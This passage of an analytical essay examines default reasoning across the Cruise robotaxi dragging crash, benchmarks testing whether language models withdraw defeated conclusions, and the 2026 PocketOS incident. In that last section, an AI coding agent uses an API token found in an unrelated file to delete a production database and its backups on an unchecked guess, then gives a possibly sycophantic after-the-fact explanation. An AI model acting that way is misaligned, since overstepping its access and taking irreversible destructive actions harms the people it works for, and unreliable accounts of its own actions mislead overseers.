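Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The first impact may have been avoidable. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. This fits poorly with the firm's conclusion that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds before the car would have needed to brake. The second movement is the clearer failure because the car had already stopped.

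Exponent attributed that movement mainly to the software mistaking the collision for a side impact. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision. The lidar sensors supplying those data could detect only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It rated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, and its response to a less severe impact was to stop in the outermost lane.

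The car was already in the outermost lane, so with a correct map the software should have determined that no pullover was necessary. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. Exponent counts this location error as a contributing factor. The dragging thus depended on this error as well as the mistake about where the woman was.

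### The missing exception

In Reiter's notation, the rule that moved the car amounts to a normal default:

SideImpact : MayPullOver / MayPullOver

After a side impact, the car may pull over unless something rules it out. This is usually reasonable, because a robotaxi should get out of the way after another vehicle scrapes its door. But the rule relies on the unstated assumption that nobody is under the car.

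Adding ¬PersonUnder to the justification, the obvious repair, would have changed nothing in this crash, because the car never concluded that a person was underneath it. Such an exception works only if the system recognises the victim, so it fails in the cases where that is hardest.

The Shuttle advisor's rule about faults offers a better pattern, because it assumes that a part works only if there is no evidence that the part *may* be faulty. Applied to the robotaxi, it gives:

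SideImpact : MayPullOver ∧ ¬PersonMayBeUnder / MayPullOver

If the car has hit something that could be a person and has not since located it clear of the wheels, a strict rule would add the conclusion that a person may be under the car. Losing track of someone would then block the pullover. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* similarly recommends that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath.

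Cruise had already taken this cautious approach to classifying objects. Its collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, even if it could not classify the object. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover. The software responded as though the car had hit a person, but the car still drove on because the software had no equally cautious assumption about where that person was.

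People immediately recognised this case as an exception to the fallback. According to Luu's notes on the investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, someone at a meeting between Cruise and NHTSA the next day remarked that moving was "the last thing you would want to do" with a pedestrian underneath. The participants disagree about whether a Cruise engineer or an official said it first.

### What should have overturned the default

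The car had several pieces of evidence against pulling over:

| Observation | What it suggested | Why the car still moved |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian tracked for over half a minute had vanished nearby | She could be anywhere close to the car | The software stopped tracking her and did not treat her disappearance as a hazard |
| Something occupied the road directly ahead just before impact | The impact was frontal | The software took the impact's location from object tracks, which put her at the side |
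| A wheel ran over something | Something was, or had been, under the car | The anti-lock brakes reacted, but the choice of manoeuvre stayed the same |
| The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact onwards | She was partly under the car | The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them |
| The wheels turned by different amounts | Something was obstructing the car | The software did stop the car, but only four seconds after it had moved off |

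The pedestrian's disappearance was an undercutting defeater. It removed the reason for trusting any estimate of her position, though it did not show that she was under the car. The object ahead was a rebutting defeater for the conclusion that the impact was at the side, because the car had braked for something in front of it only a quarter of a second before it recorded the side collision.

All but the last of these observations began before the car moved off, so the correction could have come in time. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car had this information, but the rule that selected the manoeuvre did not use it.

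According to Luu, the car finally stopped because its systems wrongly reported a failed wheel speed sensor. Without that error, it might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

Cruise also had people who could have overturned the default. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over, so they had no chance to intervene. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* argues that cars should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even under public pressure to clear the road.

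A wait alone might not have been enough, because the remote team initially described the crash as a "minor collision" and a hurried operator could have approved the pullover on that basis. The safer rule is for the car to stay where it is until someone confirms that the person is clear of it, rather than to move if nobody objects within a few seconds.

### Stopping or pulling over

Suppose a car has hit something that may be a person and has not located them. The illustrative numbers below count only the extra loss from the car's next action. Needlessly blocking a lane until someone has checked the scene counts as 1 unit, and dragging a trapped person counts as 1,000.

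| | Nobody is under the car | Someone is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 1: a blocked lane, with some risk of a second crash | 0: the car does not drag the person |
| Pull over | 0: the lane is clear | 1,000: further injury, possibly fatal |

If p is the probability that someone is under the car, the expected loss is 1,000p from pulling over and 1 − p from staying. Pulling over is better only if p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so the acceptance threshold for "nobody is underneath" is about 99.9 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, nobody is under the car in 99 cases out of 100, yet pulling over has an expected loss of 10 units, against 0.99 for staying.

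The threshold depends on the road. On a fast, unlit road, a stationary car could cause a fatal crash. If the harm from staying there is 100 units instead of 1, pulling over is better up to a probability of about 9 per cent. On Fifth Street, the speed limit was 25 mph, the Nissan had stopped alongside, and the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over had little benefit.

The crash record gives only a rough estimate of p. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and in at least one of them the pedestrian ended up under the car. Five cases are far too few for a reliable rate. The software also applied its rule for people to objects it could not classify, many of which would not have been people, and this lowers the share. Still, one in five is 200 times the threshold in the example.

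In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with this defect and a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which sounds much more reassuring. After the crash, its chief executive also called the event extremely rare when defending the decision to keep the fleet running. Such a rate helps a company estimate how many people a fleet will injure, but it is the wrong figure for choosing what a car should do after an impact, because the rare collision has already happened. That choice should depend on how often someone is under the car when it has just hit a possible person and lost track of them.

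Waiting briefly for remote staff to check can be better than either action. Suppose that blocking the lane for ten seconds counts as a loss of 0.05 units and that the staff can always tell whether someone is underneath. Waiting then beats an immediate pullover whenever p exceeds 1 in 20,000. If the staff overlook one trapped person in ten, waiting still beats an immediate pullover at almost any realistic probability, but once p passes about 0.9 per cent, the car should stay until someone at the scene has looked. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the value of asking depends on how reliable the answer is.

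### The recall and later guidance

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 cars. It reported that with the update, the car in the 2 October collision would have remained stationary. The filing does not describe the new rule or how often it would keep a car stopped in traffic unnecessarily. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, the claim covers only the case the company already knew it had to fix. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations.

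By then, a dispute over disclosure had badly damaged the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found no proof of intent to mislead, but concluded that staff had relied on a video played over a poor connection to show the dragging and never mentioned it aloud.

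A similar gap appeared at Zoox. On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider ran into one of the company's stationary robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle and resume driving. Zoox paused its driverless service and updated all 270 vehicles within two weeks. The report also mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but does not explain why the robotaxi moved after this impact.

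A best practice from AVSC (2025), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, divides a crash into five stages and makes recommendations for decisions in the stage immediately after impact. The harms it aims to reduce include further injuries, which are the main risk of moving the vehicle, and secondary crashes, which are the main risk of leaving it in place.

Holland & Knight (2026) report that the US government is updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and that the topics include post-crash protocols and remote assistance. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes separate work on safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also pressing companies to keep their cars out of the way of ambulances. Developers therefore have reason to make robotaxis move sooner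 in some situations and wait longer in others.

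## Tests of whether language models withdraw defeated conclusions

Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could trace each conclusion the cars' software drew to a rule that engineers had written. A language model has no such list of defaults. Researchers test whether it will withdraw a conclusion by giving it facts and rules, letting it conclude something, supplying a defeater and asking again.

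Such tests go back to at least 2020, when the δ-NLI dataset had models judge whether a new fact strengthened or weakened an inference. LogicNMR added explicit default rules in 2022, BoardgameQA added contradictory sources in 2023, and Belief-R tested the revision of earlier conclusions in 2024. Some of these tests are now too easy. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scores above 92 per cent on both LogicNMR and BoardgameQA. DeReLab and ArgGYM, published in August and September 2026, can generate new problems, and a program computes the correct answers.

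### How DeReLab builds a conversation

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) describes a generator that turns a graph of objects, properties and default rules into a conversation. The objects have made-up names such as Kitylu or Deraw, so a model cannot answer from memory, as it could if asked whether penguins fly. Replacing these with real names such as "mandolin" barely changed the scores on default problems.

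The model first receives the background facts and rules and must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether they support a hypothesis. It then receives new facts one at a time and answers the same question after each one. On default problems, it must also classify each new fact as strengthening the support, weakening it or having no effect.

Suppose the background is that the Zibber is metallic, that metallic objects are generally heavy, and that heavy objects generally sink. The hypothesis is that the Zibber sinks.

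| Step | New fact | Does the information support the hypothesis? | Effect of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Yes | |
| 1 | The Zibber is heavy | Yes | Strengthens |
| 2 | The Zibber is blue | Yes | None |
| 3 | The Zibber is an exception to the rule that heavy objects sink | No | Weakens |
| 4 | The Zibber is not edible | No | None |

A program finds the correct answers by tracing the paths through the graph from the object to the property in question, using only the facts revealed so far. Direct evidence about the object overrides anything it inherits, and a more specific class overrides a more general one. If two conflicting paths are equally specific, the answer is "unknown".

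Some conversations contain two experts, one more reliable than the other. The less reliable expert may claim that a rule in the chain does not hold, and the more reliable one then supplies another rule that bypasses the gap and restores the conclusion. There are also inheritance problems, in which a property passes from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks it. In the branching version, a block on one subcategory must not affect its siblings.

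### What the nine models did

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on 900 conversations, half easy and half hard, with 18,390 question turns. A hard default problem has a chain of 10 to 20 properties. They ran one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The main comparison covers turns in which the model had just answered "yes". The model should have kept that answer if the next fact supported the hypothesis and switched to "no" if the fact defeated it. The table shows how often some of the models did so.

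| Model | Kept a supported conclusion (default problems) | Gave up a defeated one (default problems) | Labelled the defeater as weakening (default problems) | Gave up a defeated one (inheritance problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 62.3% |
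| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 68.6% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap between the first two columns confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. They found a statistically significant gap in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type they could test.

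GPT-5-mini had the strangest results: it identified 95.4 per cent of the defeaters as weakening the hypothesis but revised its answer correctly in only 20.3 per cent of those turns. *AhaPro* (2026) reports a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, when solving rebuses, which are puzzles that represent words with pictures. In more than half of the cases where the model explicitly noted a conflict in its reasoning, it made no useful revision afterwards.

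Extended thinking nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias on default problems, but it also lowered the share of supported conclusions that the model kept, from 97.6 to 88.1 per cent.

The name "confirmation bias" goes somewhat beyond what was measured, since a program that answered "yes" to everything would show the largest possible gap without having any beliefs to protect. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study why the bias occurs. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that seven models released since 2025 leaned the opposite way from people on confirmation bias, but it used only five items per bias and treats this result as weak evidence.

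### "No" or "unknown"?

Some of the models' apparent failure to withdraw conclusions may come from the scoring. The new fact at step 3 is an undercutting defeater, so it gives no reason to think that the Zibber floats. Reiter's logic would then leave the question open, and a careful reasoner might answer "unknown", which DeReLab marks as wrong.

The instructions for inheritance problems call for the answer "no" if something explicitly blocks inheritance, while those for default problems do not define "no". This difference could help explain why GPT-5-mini handled defeaters almost perfectly on inheritance problems but so badly on default ones. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the performance gap to the greater variety of updates in default problems, and both explanations may be partly right.

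Another of their measurements, on stretches of conversation in which the correct answer had changed by the end, also suggests that GPT-5-mini was not simply repeating "yes". GPT-5-mini finished with its original, now wrong, answer in 2.0 per cent of these stretches, compared with 43.3 per cent for GPT-5.1. The models either caught up later in the conversation or moved to "unknown", and the published tables do not separate the two. The 3.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 is therefore a lower bound on how often it stopped asserting a defeated conclusion. The distinction matters because "unknown" is enough to stop a program that acts only on "yes".

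### Reversing the two questions

Answering "no" first may make a model more likely to label the new fact as weakening. To measure this effect, Sadhu and colleagues reran six models on default problems, asking for the label before the answer.

| Model | Defeaters labelled as weakening: usual order | Label first | Bias gap: usual order | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% | 9 points | 8 points |
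| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% | 8 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% | 67 points | 82 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 73.2% | 28.8% | −1 point | 26 points |

The gap persisted or grew, so the order of the questions did not create it. But the models were much worse at recognising a defeater when they had not yet answered the main question. When they had answered it first, much of their apparent knowledge of the defeater's effect was probably an inference from that answer. GPT-5-mini was not among the six models, so its 95.4 per cent may be inflated in the same way.

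System designers have reason not to rely on a separate "does this change anything?" check before each action. Gemma-4-31B would have missed about three-quarters of the defeaters at such a check, even though it went on to revise most of its answers correctly.

Only two of the ten configurations in DeReLab used extended reasoning, and the test included none of the newest systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. The instructions also required one-word answers, so the other models had no room to work through a long chain. People did not take the test, so how well they would do is unknown. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people on a different task, judging whether an argument is persuasive enough to change someone's view. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.178.

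### Arguments that defeat other arguments

In DeReLab, the new fact either defeats the conclusion or it doesn't. Real defeaters can themselves turn out to be wrong, and ArgGYM tests this by having arguments attack and defend one another. Three arguments about the hospital patient show how its logic works:

- A: Her record lists no penicillin allergy, so she has none.
- B: A letter reports an allergy, so she has one.
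- C: The letter is about another patient with the same name, so it is no evidence about her.

B rebuts A, and C undercuts B. Another type of attack, undermining, disputes a premise, for example by denying that the record is hers. A successful attack is called a defeat, and some attacks succeed only if the attacking argument is strong enough.

Most of ArgGYM's tasks then use a cautious rule called grounded semantics. One accepts every argument that nothing defeats, rejects every argument that an accepted one defeats, then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here one accepts C first, then rejects B, and then accepts A again. If C did not exist and A and B were equally strong, each would defeat the other and both would remain undecided, just as a skeptical reasoner leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

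Deveci and colleagues wrote twelve types of task. Six require analysis, such as determining the status of several claims, finding why a claim fails, or predicting which claims will change after an update. The other six require construction, such as adding premises or rules that overturn or rescue a claim. The fixed test has 1,440 problems spread evenly over the tasks and over 15 levels of increasing complexity. A problem counts as solved only if the whole answer is correct. The researchers checked the answer key by recomputing it with a second, independently written program, and the results matched for the status of every claim.

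They tested 18 models. The table gives the best result for five of them.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting and 82.4 per cent on its highest. Even on the highest setting, it fully explained why a claim had failed in only 57.5 per cent of cases. The test did not include Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

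The weaker models were often nearly right. When asked to determine the status of several claims, Qwen3.5-27B earned 84.5 per cent of the partial credit in the last five levels but solved only 10 per cent of the problems completely. The hospital's twenty assumptions raised the same difficulty, but the models' errors were not independent. They clustered in particular problems, so the models solved more problems completely than the error rate per claim would suggest.

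### Training a model to revise

Because a program checks the answers, it can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way. Its success rate rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent on problems it had not seen in training, and from 6.2 to 38.4 per cent on levels harder than any it had practised.

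Most of the improvement came from building arguments, where the success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On analysis, it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. The model thus became good at producing defeaters but remained poor at working out what a given set of defeaters implies, which is the ability that the software in Tempe and San Francisco needed.

The improvement also carried over poorly to Belief-R, the older test of whether a model revises an earlier conclusion in ordinary language. The model scored 49.9 per cent before training and 49.6 per cent afterwards, and both times it almost never revised its conclusion when new evidence required it. The trained model did somewhat worse on questions about exceptions and priorities in LogicBench, another older dataset. This was a single training run on a small model, so a larger model or a different reward might give a different result.

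### Newer models and easier revisions

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) gave six models 336 tasks based on a database of gene functions. In the 36 tasks that test revision, an observation contradicts one prediction of a theory, and the model must add an exception that withdraws that prediction and keeps all the others. The newest OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all 336 tasks under two styles of prompt.

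The other four models failed mainly because they used the wrong answer format or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, solved 133 tasks with one prompt style and all 336 with the other. No valid answer to the 36 revision tasks changed a prediction that should have been kept.

Cooper and colleagues consider their own test too easy. If a theory predicts that birds fly and someone observes a penguin that doesn't, a model can pass by making an exception for that one penguin, even though the theory will still wrongly predict that other penguins fly. A simple search program also solved all 336 tasks. The researchers are developing a version in which the exception must apply to other penguins but not to other birds. *ABD* (2026), which had eleven leading models propose exceptions to default rules, likewise reports that the stronger models soon reach the maximum score if any valid exception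 counts. It therefore also scores models on how few things they mark as abnormal.

In these tests, somebody points out the conflict. *STALE* (2026) instead examines whether a model notices on its own that something it learns later makes an earlier memory out of date. According to *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), the best model did so in 55.2 per cent of *STALE*'s 400 scenarios. Models may therefore find it harder to recognise that a revision is due than to carry it out.

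### Giving up a conclusion that still stands

A model can also withdraw a conclusion that still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* with a task where the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority. The answer should still be B, because B also has the highest score.

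Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, all chose correctly at the start. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 per cent when it should have stayed the same. They often treated the loss of one reason as the loss of the conclusion, an error that Doyle's reason maintenance avoids.

Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the figure from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about 9 percentage points. Training on the task brought all five to nearly 99 per cent or above, but the benefit on other kinds of problem was modest and uneven.

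Qwen3-32B without extended thinking held on to defeated conclusions in DeReLab, while models of the same generation dropped sound ones in this experiment. Both results could occur if models react to the wording of an update instead of working out which conclusions still follow. The word "withdraw" sounds like an instruction to change the answer, and an exception in a long chain is easy to overlook. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

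In medical prediction, an earlier conclusion can strongly influence a later one. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. For their main model, Qwen3-8B, they kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, predictions were less accurate overall when the models saw their own previous estimates. Qwen3-8B could barely distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients even without a previous estimate, so these results are better evidence about small models than about a system that a hospital might use.

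Zeng and Zhang also tried accepting a revision only when the patient's respiratory measurements supported it. The accepted revisions were more reliable but fewer.

### Counting the two errors separately

DeReLab and ArgGYM count a missed retraction and a needless one as one error each. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separate them for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model reverses, and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. Reconsidering changes accuracy by:

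(1 − a)b − ah

Reconsidering answers raises a model's accuracy only if b/h exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the share of first answers that are right, b is the probability that the model reverses a wrong answer, and h is the probability that it reverses a right one. A model whose first answers are 90 per cent right must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Tang and Lin told models that another assistant, described as an expert, disagreed with them, but gave no reasons for the disagreement. Accuracy fell in all five models in the main experiment, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 met this condition on b/h, while GPT-5.6-terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not.

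The formula still weights both errors equally. If leaving a wrong answer in place does 20 times as much harm as reversing a right one, the required ratio falls from 9 to 9/20, or 0.45. Even a model that reversed right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones would then do more good than harm by reconsidering.

As an illustration, the next table applies the same weighting to DeReLab's default problems. Sadhu and colleagues do not report this calculation. A needless retraction has a weight of 1 and a missed one has a weight of 20. Every wrong answer after a defeater, including "unknown", counts as a missed retraction. The last column assumes that the models would make errors at the same rates if only one update in 100 were a defeater. In the test, defeaters made up about half of the turns counted here.

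| Model | Errors per turn, counted equally | Loss per turn, weighted 20 to 1 | Weighted loss if 1 update in 100 is a defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.50 | 9.7 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 9.1 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.36 | 7.1 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini are almost tied when missed and needless retractions are weighted equally. If a missed retraction counts 20 times as much as a needless one, GPT-5-mini does better because it misses fewer. GPT-5.1 does better when defeaters are rare, since it makes far fewer needless retractions.

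Under this weighting, a useless program that dropped its conclusion after every update would lose at most about 0.5 units per turn in the current test, less than any of these models. If only one update in 100 were a defeater, the same program would lose 0.99 units per turn and rank last.

With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B misses many fewer retractions but makes more needless ones. If a missed retraction is 20 times as bad as a needless one, extended thinking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.8 per cent of updates are defeaters. A developer deciding whether to use it would have to measure that share in the system's actual use, as well as the harm each kind of error does.

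## The PocketOS database deletion, 2026: a guess about what a command would affect

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only a test system. Unlike the cars in Tempe and San Francisco, it could have taken time to check without making anything worse.

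### The sequence, and who reported it

Programmers usually try out changes in a test copy of their system, called staging, before making them in production, the system that customers use. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not work.
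2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send a "volumeDelete" command with the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. All this took nine seconds, by Crane's account.

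Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token on the user's machine and the deletion of a production volume. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's purpose, the nine seconds and the agent's later statement. Some days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on their part in the incident.

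Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane's post, published on Saturday 25 April, dates it to the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, but it was the day after Crane's post.

### Six assumptions behind one command

The deletion did so much damage because several assumptions made by different parties were all false. The estimates of how much effort it would take to check them are rough.

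| Assumption | Who relied on it | A check that would have tested it | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume belongs only to staging | The agent, by its own statement | Look up the volume in every environment | Seconds |
| A token that works is one the agent may use | The agent, judging by what it did | Ask Crane | A few minutes' interruption |
| The token can manage only domains | Crane | Look up its type, or try to list volumes with it | A minute or two |
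| A deleted volume can be restored | Anyone who knew only Railway's dashboard | Read the API documentation, or delete an empty volume | Minutes |
| The backups will survive the loss of the volume | Anyone relying on them as the only copy | Read the documentation, then restore from a copy kept elsewhere | Minutes to read, perhaps hours to restore |
| A request with a valid token is one the customer intends | Railway | Ask for confirmation, or delay the deletion | Interrupted scripts, or two days of extra storage |

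The first is a normal default in Reiter's sense, WorkingInStaging : OnlyStagingAffected / OnlyStagingAffected. It is usually right, since a staging environment is meant to contain mistakes. Running "railway volume list" would have shown information that could have defeated it. A customer's post on Railway's forum, *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard*, reproduces the command's output, which shows the environment, the attached service and the storage used.

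However, the lookup had to cover every environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in an environment. The agent's statement raises the possibility that staging and production shared one volume ID, while Railway's account calls the volume a production volume. If the two environments shared an ID, a lookup confined to staging might have shown a staging database and seemed to confirm the guess.

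Railway had encouraged the assumption that deletions were reversible. Its *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that deleted volumes could now be restored for 48 hours. It did not mention that this applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Commands sent through the API, the interface for programs, still deleted volumes immediately. The API documentation describes the deletion as permanent, so a quick check would have given the agent reason to stop.

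Railway's *Backups* also included a written warning: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Another guide, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, tells customers that a backup they have never restored is unverified. But restoring a snapshot while the original volume exists doesn't test what happens when the volume is gone, so a customer's test can succeed and still miss this problem.

Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of losing its database in a given year, and a 1 per cent chance that its backup is unusable when needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is 1 in 10,000. If deleting the database also deletes the backup, the chance can be as high as 1 in 100, the same as with no backup.

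Most of the checks would have been very minor delays compared with these losses. Crane reports spending all of Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings. Suppose that this took ten hours and that nothing else went wrong. A ten-second lookup that reliably caught the mistake would save time on average if the chance of a mistake were above 1 in 3,600. Interrupting Crane for five minutes would do so if the chance were above 1 in 120. Both figures leave out the customers' losses and the possibility of permanent data loss, so the real thresholds were lower.

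### What the deletion cost

Crane wrote in his post that he had been waiting more than 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. He does not say how long they had no service. Many reports instead mention a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, records one along with "significant data loss".

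Because of the gaps, rental firms had no record of bookings for people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. PocketOS's staff and customers reconstructed the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined within the last three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway says in its account that the customer has all its data back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Leib reports that, according to both sides, it took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in direct contact. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

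So the deletion caused a weekend of disruption and emergency work, not the permanent loss of three months of records. Judging the decision to delete by that smaller loss would be a mistake. Suppose the permanent loss would have been as bad as losing 100 days of work, and the temporary loss was as bad as losing 2. Even someone who thought recovery 90 per cent likely should have expected a wrong deletion to lose the equivalent of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 days, almost six times the actual loss.

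Nobody at PocketOS had grounds to be even 90 per cent confident that the data could be recovered. The documentation said that deleting the volume would also delete its backups, and after the deletion they appeared to be gone. The data survived in a separate set of "disaster backups", which Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that he knew about them.

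Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database with an SQL command cited PocketOS and asked Railway to check for such a snapshot. The person who replied said the two scenarios were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

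Similar accidents have ended worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased months of editing, and the show could not air.

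### Why "I guessed" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying", had not read Railway's documentation and had broken every principle it was given. Press reports called this a confession. The reply is a useful list of what a careful agent would have done, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

A language model asked such a question writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation so far, which here included the deletion, an upset user and, by Crane's account, a set of safety rules. The reply opens by quoting an emphatic rule against guessing and then says the model guessed, so the model may have taken its explanation from the rule. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, so a user who expects an admission of fault may get one regardless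 of what happened.

The reply also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent may have failed to extend the rule to a similar case rather than ignored a rule that plainly applied, and the two faults call for different remedies.

Parts of the statement are easy to check against a log of the session, which would show whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. The log might also contain reasoning that the model wrote before the command, which would be better evidence than an answer given afterwards, though still imperfect. Anthropic found no seriously misleading reasoning in its assessment of Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that its tools for studying the question in depth were limited. Crane's post quotes only what the agent wrote after the deletion.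 To find the cause, somebody would have to rerun the situation many times, varying one thing at a time, as controlled studies of agents' assumptions do.

### The model, the token, the missing confirmation and the backups

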